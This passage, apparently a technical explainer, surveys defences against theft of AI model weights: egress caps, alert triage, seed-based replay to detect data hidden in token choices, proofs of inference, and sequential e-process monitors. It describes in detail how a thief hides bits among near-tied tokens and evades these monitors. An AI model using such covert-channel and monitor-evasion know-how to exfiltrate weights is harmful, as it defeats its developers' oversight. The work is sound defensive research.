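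A reader of Karvonen's post made a related objection, that a company should compress predictable text and lower its cap instead of just checking that the text is predictable. Karvonen replied that a company could do both, and that less data can be hidden in natural-sounding text than in nonsense, though he had no figures for how much less. The filter also works best against a thief who controls a few machines but not the network exit where the filter runs.

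### A hundred thousand flags a day

Even a very accurate filter produces too many flags for people to read. If a service sends a billion responses a day and the filter wrongly flags 0.01% of them, staff get 100,000 false flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

Almost all the flags would be false because stolen data is so rare. Let b be the share of responses that contain stolen data, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate. Then:

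share of flags that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If 1,000 of the billion responses contain stolen data and the filter catches 90% of them, staff get 900 real flags along with the 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are real. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

This problem is less serious for a large theft. The thief with 200,000 fake accounts receives about 1.3 million responses a day. A filter that caught 1% of them would add 13,000 flags, raising the daily total by 13%. Staff might notice the increase even if no single flag was worth reading, but a new product feature could cause a similar rise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise combine weak evidence from many responses, because an alarm based on a single token went off on nearly all honest traffic.

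Security teams already have to find rare attacks among many ordinary alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a measurement from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, were real attacks. Another 49% correctly flagged the activity they were designed to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason.

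Staff respond by adding exceptions, such as one for a backup program that reads whole disks. Each exception makes sense on its own but creates a gap. If an exception is tied to a protected folder, an attacker must first gain access to that folder, but an exception tied only to a program's name offers almost no protection.

Ranking the alerts is a better way to save time. Canale judged each system by how many attacks staff would find if they read its highest-ranked alerts first and stopped after ten false alarms a day. Simple rules caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Within the limit of ten, they found almost none, while the best system found 71%.

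That system combines signals about the same person or machine and gives less weight to rules that often fire. A signal with severity s, from a rule that fires f times a day, gets the weight w = s / (1 + f/10). The system then updates the risk score, r:

new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Suppose an engineer logs in from an unknown laptop. If the rule for this event has a severity of 0.6 and fires ten times a day, the risk becomes 0.3. The engineer's personal job then loads the production checkpoint, which triggers a rule with a severity of 0.8 that fires twice a day. This second signal has a weight of 0.67 and raises the combined risk to 0.77, above the alarm threshold of 0.7, which neither event would have reached alone.

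The risk score halves every six hours so that old suspicions don't pile up. If the engineer waited a day between the two steps, the combined risk would be only 0.67 and nobody would get an alert. A longer half-life keeps signals in the score for longer, but in one of Canale's tests, extending it from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from 10 to 120 a day.

Canale also tried using language models to review the alerts. They dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had found. The models did better when fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to staff. That version caught 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day.

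### From the alarm to the cut connection

Someone has to read each alarm, identify the machine and account involved, decide whether the theft is real, and cut the connection if it is. They also have to disable the stolen credentials, or the thief may continue from another machine. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025) models theft as a contest in which every alert stops the transfer at once. It acknowledges that real staff might dismiss many alerts as false, which gives the thief more time.

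The time this takes matters far more if the company has no egress limit. The table shows how much a thief could send before the connection is cut, using the earlier examples of a one-terabyte daily cap and an uncapped 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

| Time until the cut | With the cap | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 0.4 gigabytes | 440 gigabytes |
| 9 minutes | 6 gigabytes | 6.7 terabytes |
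| 29 minutes | 20 gigabytes | A ten-terabyte model, with time to spare |
| 60 hours (a weekend) | 2.5 terabytes | The same |

The middle two rows match response times in Canale's simulation. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate a machine or account on its own, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the company contained only 17 attacks. Two of the model's 16 daily interventions affected innocent activity, such as an engineer's response to an emergency. Canale would limit automatic action to cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

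OpenAI has set time limits for a related problem, its own models misbehaving during training and tests. According to TechSpot, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that the team in charge then has 30 minutes to prove the alert false or must pause the work. This rule discourages staff from keeping an expensive job running while the evidence is unclear, as they did in June when they let a test continue after an alert about its package proxy.

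In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A researcher or a monitoring system can give the order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room itself fails, it blocks all such output. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act. The rest of the job can keep running, so Control Room would not stop an intruder who was copying the weights file directly, and someone would have to block the network connection instead.

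Cutting a data centre's connection also cuts off paying customers, so an engineer on a night shift may hesitate or call a manager first. A company can avoid this delay by deciding in advance who may order a cut and on what evidence. It could let any engineer on duty disconnect a server but require two people to reconnect it. An insider on duty could still ignore an alarm, but could not undo a colleague's decision alone.

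Investigators sometimes want a company to delay acting against a suspect. OpenAI restricted Alfozan's access in stages and coordinated the timing of the dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. A company that suspects weight theft could block the transfer immediately and leave the suspect's other access in place while it gathers evidence.

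## Replaying model responses to find hidden data

A thief who controls an inference server can get data past a perplexity filter by hiding it in the choice between ordinary words. If "big" and "large" fit equally well, for example, one can stand for a 0 and the other for a 1. An accomplice who knows the code can recover the bits, but anyone else reading the response would see nothing odd.

A better text filter can't solve this problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. If standard cryptography works, then for any practical test, some method of hiding data, possibly a slow one, sets off the test barely more often than honest text does. But the hidden data can't exceed the randomness in honest responses. If a model has a million equally likely responses to a prompt, its response can hide about 20 bits, and if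 it has only one possible response, it can't hide any.

A language model's randomness comes from a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same sampling seed. A defender who knows the seed can therefore work out almost exactly what an honest server would have written. The paper uses this predictability to expose hidden data.

### From the log to an investigation

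The scheme has five steps:

1. The gateway logs every prompt and response, along with the sampling seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks a secret random sample of the logged responses.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each one and uses the seed to work out which token the model should have picked at every position.
4. It scores each token by how easily ordinary numerical noise could explain any difference.
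5. It combines the scores by response, customer or machine, and passes unusual cases to the security team.

The paper suggests starting with mild measures, such as limiting the output of the account or machine behind the flags. If the flags continue, the team can isolate the machine, examine its code and contact the customer. To protect privacy, the company can count suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and investigate further only when a count gets high.

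The customer normally already has a response by the time the verification server replays it. A company could instead hold back each response until it passed and regenerate any that failed. This would block hidden data as well as detect it, but the company would have to replay every response and customers would wait longer.

Replaying a response takes less server time than generating it one token at a time. The verification server already has the finished text, so it can process every position at once, as a model does when it reads a prompt. The paper estimates that this mode, known as prefill, typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second as generation.

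Working from the finished text also keeps one mismatch from affecting later comparisons. If the server's response begins "the cat sat beside" and the replay would have produced "on" instead of "beside", the verifier records the mismatch and then predicts the word after "beside".

The company needs to replay only a small sample of responses. If 1% of responses contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Suppose a service sends 500 million two-kilobyte responses a day, or one terabyte of text, and replays one in every 10,000. A thief who filled whole responses with raw weights would send about 20 megabytes, on average, before the verifier picked one of those responses. Copying a one-terabyte model this way would take 500 million responses, and the verifier would replay about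 50,000 of them.

Replaying only a sample of responses offers much less protection for small secrets. If a thief needs only one response to send a password, there is a 99.99% chance that the verifier never replays that response.

### How a seed fixes the model's choices

To generate each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, makes this pick with the Gumbel-max method.

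Suppose a response so far reads "The sky is" and there are three candidates for the next token. The generator uses the seed to produce a random number, u, between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The server converts each u to noise, g = −ln(−ln u), adds the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

| Token | Probability, p | ln p | Random number, u | Noise, g | Total |
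|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| clear | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.72 | 1.11 | −0.09 |
| grey | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.23 | −0.39 | −2.69 |

The model gives "blue" a probability of 60%, "clear" 30% and "grey" 10%, so over many seeds the server would pick them in those proportions. With this seed and these probabilities, however, every server picks "clear". If a thief sends "blue" to signal a bit, the sentence still reads naturally, but the replay reveals the wrong token.

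Some other programs, including Ollama, use one random number per token position. They lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the token whose segment contains the number. The paper gives a separate scoring formula for this method, but its experiments all use Gumbel-max.

### Why honest replays sometimes differ

Two honest servers can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

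The order of additions depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the server batches together, which changes from moment to moment. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". Rounding differences can have a larger effect in these models because even a tiny one can send a token to a different expert.

Suppose the verification server calculates probabilities of 0.602 for "blue" and 0.298 for "clear". It still picks "clear" by a comfortable margin. But if the random number for "clear" had been 0.664 instead of 0.72, "clear" would have led by only 0.002 on the first server, and the verification server would have picked "blue". Honest mismatches are therefore most common where two tokens are nearly tied.

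Mismatches are also rare. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when responses were replayed with the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually two or three candidates. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured mismatch rates of 0.40% and 0.55% in two conventional models and 1.65% and 1.75% in two mixture-of-experts models.

A large commercial service adds noise of its own. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a test in which OpenAI's 4o-mini answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. The researchers arranged the responses as a tree, with a branch wherever two responses diverged. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% when the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware.

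Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove the rounding differences. The verifier could then require an exact match. This works only if both servers use the same hardware and software, which is hard to arrange for a service that runs on several kinds of chip.

### How much can pass without a flag

The paper's verifier has to tolerate numerical noise from honest servers while leaving little room for hidden data. It scores each token by its fixed-seed sampling likelihood, the probability that an honest server with that seed would have picked it, allowing for the noise. It flags the token if this likelihood is below a threshold.

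For Gumbel-max, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write the score as:

score = ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

Here, Δ is how far the token's total fell short of the winner's, and σ is how much numerical noise the verifier allows for. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. With σ set to 0.1, "clear" scores −0.7, "blue" −2.9 and "grey" about −172. A threshold of −5 accepts "clear" and "blue", so the thief can send one bit by choosing between them. A threshold of −2 accepts only "clear", but it would also cause more false alarms.

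The paper describes theft as a game to calculate how much data this rule lets through. The thief has one program on the inference server and another outside, and the two can agree on a code in advance. The inside program receives a seed and a random string of n bits, which represents the stolen weights, and writes a response. If the verifier flags the response, the thief loses. Otherwise, the outside program has to recover all n bits from it.

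Let K be the number of different responses that the verifier would accept for that prompt and seed. The outside program can receive only one of these K responses, so it can make at most K different guesses. There are 2ⁿ equally likely secrets, so:

thief's chance of winning ≤ K / 2ⁿ

A response that passes can therefore carry at most log₂ K bits, however clever the code.

The threshold limits K. Suppose the verifier accepts a response of L tokens only if an honest server would have produced it with probability at least 2^(−rL). At most 2^(rL) responses can meet this threshold, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The thief therefore gets at most r bits per token.

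The actual number is often much smaller. For example, if the verifier accepts two tokens at each of two positions in a 100-token response and only one everywhere else, K is 4 and the response can carry two bits. If the thief could send any token, the response could carry about 1,600 bits, or 16 per token.

This bound holds even if the thief and the accomplice both know the seed. A thief with the seed can look ahead for near-ties and steer the response towards them, which raises K. The company can make this harder by computing each position's random numbers from the earlier tokens and a secret key that the server doesn't have, and by limiting how many of these numbers the server can request. Suppose q tokens are acceptable at a share p of positions and only one is acceptable at the others. The paper proves that the thief then gets little more than p × log₂ q bits per token. With two acceptable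 tokens at 2% of positions, that is 0.02 bits per token.

A stricter design releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. The paper's formula for this design gives a limit of 0.86 bits per token in the same example, which is looser than the simpler design's limit. The formula appears to assume that when the verifier accepts only one token, it is never the one the thief wanted. With two possible tokens, it would be the one the thief wanted half the time by chance. Correcting for this lowers the limit to about 0.0003 bits per token, provided that the accomplice doesn't have the seed either.

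The company could also shrink K by setting a rule for how its servers break near-ties between tokens. For example, the servers could always pick the token that comes first alphabetically, so a different choice would look suspicious.

### What the guarantee depends on

These bounds apply only if a thief who controls the inference server can't also control the checks around it.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Possible protection |
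|---|---|---|
| There are no side channels | The thief can send data through, say, the timing of responses, which replay doesn't check | Send responses at a steady pace |
| The verification server is honest | It approves responses that contain hidden data | Use simple code on separate machines, or several verifiers run by different teams |
| The logs are complete and nobody can alter them unnoticed | The thief sends one response and logs an innocent one | Sign each record and store digital fingerprints of the log on several systems |
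| The thief can't predict or influence the sample | The thief hides data only in responses that the verifier won't check | Choose the sample on protected hardware |
| The thief can't choose the seeds | Responses can carry data without containing a single wrong token | Generate seeds at the gateway and limit retries |
| The verifier doesn't leak | The thief steals the verifier's copy of the weights | Let only its verdicts leave |

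The second assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because an intruder who broke into the inference servers may be able to break into a verification server that runs similar software. But the verification server doesn't have to be fast or serve customers, so the company can keep its code simple, change it rarely and connect it to the other servers only briefly. If the company suspects that an intruder has altered the current code, it can replay responses with a version from before the break-in.

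Verification also adds another copy of the weights for the company to protect. That copy is easier to contain than the ones on inference servers because the verifier has almost nothing to send out. The company could set an egress limit too low for a chatbot to work, and the verifier would still have plenty of room to send its list of verdicts.

The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its main threat model lets outside attackers choose them, but its appendix requires that nobody can choose or influence them, and warns that the guarantees "degrade sharply" otherwise. The paper advises companies not to let users set seeds, which would also stop legitimate customers, such as researchers, from setting a seed to make their results easier to reproduce.

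### Results on four open models

The researchers tested the scheme on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. Each model generated responses of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The researchers counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position and used the counts to calculate the most information any thief could have sent, without trying to smuggle data out themselves.

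The likelihood score was not accurate enough by itself. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second check, the token's rank among the model's candidates before random noise is applied. In their main results, a token with a poor score counts as "suspicious" if it is among the top eight candidates and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits, because log₂ 8 is 3.

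With both checks, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the theoretical capacity of Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses, or less than 0.08 bits per token out of a maximum of 16. If a service sends one terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, which falls in the paper's slow regime.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The discussion of the results describes the rate only as "minimal". The intended figure is probably 0.01%, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues gave in an earlier version of the abstract.

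The difference matters because the rate is per token. If the company replays 50,000 responses a day and each has about 450 tokens, a rate of 0.01% produces about 2,200 false flags a day, while a rate of 1% produces about 220,000.

Only dangerous tokens count towards this rate, and the paper's main results allow up to another 0.5% of honest tokens to be suspicious. A thief who sent only suspicious tokens could use up to three of each token's 16 bits, so the company also needs a rule for detecting when suspicious tokens become too common, which the paper leaves it to choose. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a version that raised an alarm only for dangerous tokens, it missed one of their attacks completely.

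The 200-fold slowdown compares replay with having no check on the text, which lets the thief send arbitrary tokens. Those tokens would read as gibberish and fail a perplexity filter. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumed that a more careful thief could use a tenth of each response. Reducing that share to 0.5% slows the theft 20-fold. Compressing the weights 14-fold would still cut the 200 days to about two weeks.

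However, the calculation assumes the thief has advantages that may be hard to obtain. The accomplice needs to know the seed and have a nearly exact copy of the model's probabilities. The paper argues that this is possible if the thief has already stolen a smaller model from the same company and uses its responses to steal a larger one. A thief could also distil a model that closely imitates the target on a narrow set of prompts. Thieves without such a copy would probably get much less data out.

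A thief could gain an advantage by choosing prompts that produce unusually many near-ties. The tests used ordinary conversations, and the paper leaves open how much difference such prompts would make. In further tests with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, longer prompts weakened the method slightly.

The tests also left out speculative decoding, which many companies use to speed up generation, often by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. Some versions accept any draft token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, even if the large model would have picked a different one. This gives a thief more acceptable tokens to choose from, unless the verifier also replays the small model's drafting.

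### Checking the model without checking its choices

Karvonen and colleagues developed the same replay test, called Token-DiFR, mainly to check whether companies that host open models run them as advertised. A host can save money by storing the weights less precisely, and customers may not notice the drop in quality.

The researchers generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations of three models. They measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting weights stored at four bits instead of 16, using 300 tokens of output. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the server stored the model's working memory of the conversation at eight bits.

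Differences in hardware made the test less sensitive. When the honest baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B included two kinds of chip, the standard test could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Matching the verifier's hardware and software to the server's solved this, but it also makes a single security flaw more likely to affect both.

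Other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its choice of tokens. TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer as a fingerprint, and the verifier runs the model on the same text to check whether the values match. Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the internal values with a random projection and can detect four-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, where the two sides used different chips, it reached an AUC of 0.999 with 7.25 bytes of fingerprint per token, compared with 32 bytes for TOPLOC.

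These fingerprints don't protect against hidden data. A compromised server can write any text, run the real model on it and submit a valid fingerprint, because the check confirms only that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also notes that TOPLOC's verifier needs the weights and has to repeat the model's calculation, so it saves little computation compared with replaying with the seed.

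### Mathematical proofs of a response

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. A customer or regulator could check that a response came from a particular model without having the model's weights. A developer could also use such proofs to avoid putting another copy of the weights on a verification server.

These proofs used to be far too slow. With zkLLM, a 2024 system, proving a 2,000-token response from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 13 minutes if the prover can process the finished response in one pass, as a replay does. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight and token, or about 0.4 seconds per token for that model. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of about 18 days, which assumes a separate pass for every token. They cite 803 seconds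 for one pass, which at the speed *Sable* reports is enough for about 2,000 tokens.

Newer systems are much faster. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token on a model with 32 billion weights, which comes to about 15 to 24 seconds for a 1,000-token response. This is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, partly because of a faster chip. Sable is not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs may reveal information about the weights. FlashProve, another 2026 system, is similarly fast and is zero-knowledge.

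Sable also fixes every rounding step, so the calculation has only one correct result. If the proof also covered the seed and the choice of token, a thief could not hide data in the choice of words. But the service would have to use exactly the same arithmetic when it generated the response. A developer that could arrange this could also replay the response and require an exact match, without a proof.

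Another way to reduce the computation is to prove only parts of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and had the server commit to the intermediate results before it learned which parts it had to prove. The server then proved the first and last parts and three others chosen at random. Producing the proof took 1,259 seconds. Checking it took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. If the server had cheated in one of the other 161 parts, the random selection would have had only a 1.9% chance of including that part.

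*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach, checking randomly chosen paths through the neural network. Part of its evidence that cheating would fail comes from experiments in which two natural ways of forging the intermediate results did not work.

| Method | What it confirms | Cost | Does it limit hidden data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the seed | The model would have picked these tokens, allowing for noise | One fast pass through the model for each sampled response | Yes |
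| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The model processed this text | A similar pass, plus up to tens of bytes per token | No |
| Partial proof (Lim and Yong) | The selected parts of the calculation are correct | 21 minutes for one run of a 70-billion-weight model | Only if it catches the altered part |
| Full proof (Sable) | The whole calculation follows exact rules | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a 32-billion-weight model | Yes, if it covers the seed and token choice |

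Replay is the natural choice for a developer guarding its own weights, because the developer already has everything the verifier needs. Proofs are more useful when whoever checks the response should not have access to the weights.

### Finding faults in the service

Replay flags any departure from the expected calculation, so it also detects ordinary software faults. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks in 2025. It stopped the service from picking the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in responses to English prompts or made obvious syntax errors in code. They also cite an evaluation of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which the model's use of software tools on some hosts was only 61 to 72% similar to the reference version's.

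To test whether replay could catch such problems, the researchers simulated a fault that made the server ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and pick at random from its top 2 or top 32 choices. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama-3.1-8B from modest samples. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores failed to detect the top-2 version when the honest baseline included responses from different chips, but a scoring method that gave more weight to rare, large differences detected it.

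This gives a company a reason to run a verification server even if no one ever tries to steal its weights. But engineers can't tell from a flag alone whether an attack or a bad software update caused it. If many servers start producing the same mismatches just after an update, a fault is more likely, but an intruder who tampered with the update could cause the same pattern. Replaying the responses with the previous version of the code would show whether the update changed the output, and engineers would then have to inspect the change.

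## Slow leaks and false alarms over months of monitoring

When the token a server sent doesn't match the replay, the cause may be stolen data or ordinary numerical noise. A thief in a hurry produces mismatches that noise could hardly explain, but a patient thief hides data only where noise could plausibly have changed the token, so no single token looks suspicious enough to flag. The developer can still find evidence by comparing many responses, if the thief's contain slightly more mismatches than ordinary ones, or a slightly different kind.

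Research on data hidden in images suggests how much pooling evidence helps a detector. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, describe a "square root law". If hiding data changes the statistics of the images at all, the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of images. A sender with 100 times as many images can safely hide only ten times as much data, so a detector that pools its evidence eventually catches anyone who keeps hiding data at a steady rate.

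The law doesn't cover a sender who knows exactly what honest images look like and can imitate them perfectly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) also points to theoretical models in which the hidden data can grow in proportion to the traffic. Pooling should therefore work against most patient thieves, but not against one who can match honest noise exactly.

### Why repeated checks end in a false alarm

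The simplest alarm goes off at the first token that looks suspicious enough. If an honest token looks that suspicious with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm approaches 1 as more honest tokens are checked, however small the false-alarm rate per token. If that rate is 0.01%, a set of 100 honest responses of 450 tokens each has a 99% chance of setting off the alarm. A developer who replays 50,000 such responses a day checks about 22 million tokens. Even at a rate of one in a billion, the developer would get about eight false alarms a year.

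Testing an average over many tokens can still produce false alarms if the test is repeated as data arrives. A statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate has that rate only if it is run once, because every further look at the data is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice, which one statistician called "sampling to a foregone conclusion", back to the 1940s.

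*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect in a different setting, where one language model grades another's answers and engineers watch for changes in the grading. A standard test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A traditional change detector, tuned in advance to limit false alarms, stayed within its limit but detected one real change only 8% of the time.

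### How the e-process works

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that a developer can check after every response without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a betting game. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the server is not leaking data, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the $1 ever grows to $200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the game lasts. If the server is leaking data, good bets can multiply the money quickly.

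Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied this idea to replayed responses. Between 41% and 87% of honest responses from their four models contained at least one mismatch, so betting on whether a response contains any would reveal little. They therefore also measured how clear-cut the correct token was. In the earlier example, "clear" beat "blue" by 0.22, and noise rarely overturns a lead that large. In honest responses, 10 to 40% of tokens mismatched where the lead was smallest, but fewer than 0.1% did where it was largest.

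The monitor works in four steps:

1. The developer uses 125 honest responses to choose seven thresholds for the size of the lead. For the model Qwen3-32B, these were 0, 0.05, 0.11, 0.23, 0.46, 1.02 and 2.21. A response triggers a threshold if it contains a mismatch where the correct token's lead was at least that large. Sending "blue" instead of "clear" would trigger the lowest three.
2. The developer counts how often another 125 honest responses trigger each threshold, then calculates a cautious upper bound, q, on the true rate. If 6 of the 125 trigger it, or about 5%, q is about 14%.
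3. Each threshold has a score that starts at 1. After every replayed response, the monitor multiplies the score by a factor that depends on whether the response triggered the threshold.
4. The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200.

The factor also depends on r, an estimate of how often recent traffic has triggered the threshold. For response number j, r is the number of earlier triggers plus a half, divided by j. The paper's rule is equivalent to:

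factor = r / q if the response triggers the threshold

factor = (1 − r) / (1 − q) if it doesn't

The score stays the same whenever r is at or below q. Capping the bet size also prevents any one response from cutting the score by more than half.

Suppose q is 10% and a thief's responses often trigger the threshold.

| Response | Estimate, r | Triggered? | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No | 0.56 | 0.56 |
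| 2 | 25% | Yes | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 63% | No | 0.5 (capped) | 3.5 |
| 5 | 50% | Yes | 5 | 17 |
| 6 | 58% | Yes | 5.5 (capped) | 95 |
| 7 | 64% | Yes | 5.5 (capped) | 525 |
| 8 | 69% | Yes | 5.5 (capped) | 2,888 |

If the developer used only this threshold, the alarm would go off at the seventh response. If the other six scores were close to zero, the average would pass 200 at the eighth response. With eight honest responses that never crossed the threshold, the score would have dropped to 0.42 by the fourth response and stayed there.

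The bets are fair if honest responses trigger the threshold 10% of the time, because the gains and losses then cancel out on average. For the first response, the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, or about 1. If the true rate is lower, the score tends to shrink.

The chance that honest traffic ever pushes the average to 200 is therefore at most 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that the calibration responses were unusually clean and made q too low, so the total risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Even then, if only one service in 100 ever suffered such a theft, about half of all alarms could be false.

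### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had four open models respond to prompts from real chatbot conversations, with and without hidden data. For each setting, they drew 1,000 random streams of 250 responses from a pool of 250, allowing repeats. They tested both thieves who knew the sampling seed and those who didn't. A thief who knows the seed can confine mismatches to places where honest noise tends to cause them, but sends less data as a result.

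| Model | Without the seed: median responses before the alarm | With the seed: streams caught at the low, middle and high rates | Rates with the seed, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% | 0.0069, 0.0182, 0.0357 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% | 0.0103, 0.0258, 0.0474 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% | 0.0096, 0.0238, 0.0464 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.0068, 0.0165, 0.0304 |

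The monitor caught every stream from thieves without the seed, who sent between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token, and raised no false alarms on honest streams. Thieves with the seed could send less data and often escape. The monitor for Qwen3-32B caught all the thieves with the seed at 0.0258 bits per token, in a median of 85 responses, but the monitor for Qwen3-30B-A3B missed all of them even at 0.0304 bits per token.

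Both models with poor results are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest responses contained more mismatches where the correct token had a large lead, which made a thief's mismatches harder to spot. The researchers caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause, and they recommend calibrating each combination of model and software separately.

The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 streams might suggest, because all the honest streams for a model came from the same 250 responses. The servers also handled one request at a time. A commercial service processes many at once, which adds noise and may make theft harder to detect.

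Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* why companies don't remove this noise. Turning off request batching makes a service much slower. Rewriting the low-level software so that batch size doesn't affect the results takes considerable work and adds a fixed overhead to every request.

The good results against thieves who don't have the seed depend on keeping the seed away from the compromised software, for example by picking tokens on a separate, isolated machine. The researchers don't assume the seed would stay secret if a thief controlled the whole server.

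Both tested attacks needed an accomplice who could see the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Anthropic's main interface doesn't return these, OpenAI doesn't list the feature for GPT-5.6, and Google is phasing it out for Gemini 3. Withholding the probabilities would stop these attacks, but a thief might still be able to send data more slowly through the text alone.

### The earlier rule as an alarm

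The researchers ran the same tests with the token labels from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, raising an alarm at the first token labeled "dangerous". This rule missed every stream from thieves without the seed and flagged every honest stream used for comparison.

The results look backwards because the rule can classify only low-ranked tokens as dangerous. These thieves used only high-ranked tokens, which the rule labels "suspicious" at worst. Benign noise occasionally causes a mismatch on a low-ranked token, and one such token is enough to trigger the alarm.

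The earlier paper did not propose this alarm. It let the company running the service decide how to combine evidence, on the grounds that nobody knows in advance how a thief will spread the data. A rule that counted suspicious tokens might have caught the thieves without the seed, but the comparison didn't include one.

### How long an undetected theft would take

At 0.0304 bits per token, sending a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) takes about 260 trillion tokens. A service that generates 250 billion tokens a day, roughly one terabyte of plain text, would need about 1,050 days. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut this to about 66 days.

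Larger services produce far more text. The table uses the earlier estimates of GPT-5.5's size and of how much text Gemini 4 Neon's API and all Google's model APIs produce. The larger model starts at eight bits per weight, so the same heavy compression shrinks it only sevenfold.

| Case | Weights | Tokens written per day | Time, uncompressed | Time, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1 terabyte | 250 billion | 1,050 days | 66 days |
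| Traffic of Gemini 4 Neon's API | 9.7 terabytes | 625 billion | 11 years | 590 days |
| Traffic of all Google's model APIs | 9.7 terabytes | 4.6 trillion | 550 days | 80 days |

These times are for a thief who hides data in every response and whose accomplices can read all of them. A thief limited to 0.2% of the traffic, like the one with 200,000 fake accounts, would need 500 times as long at the same rate per response.

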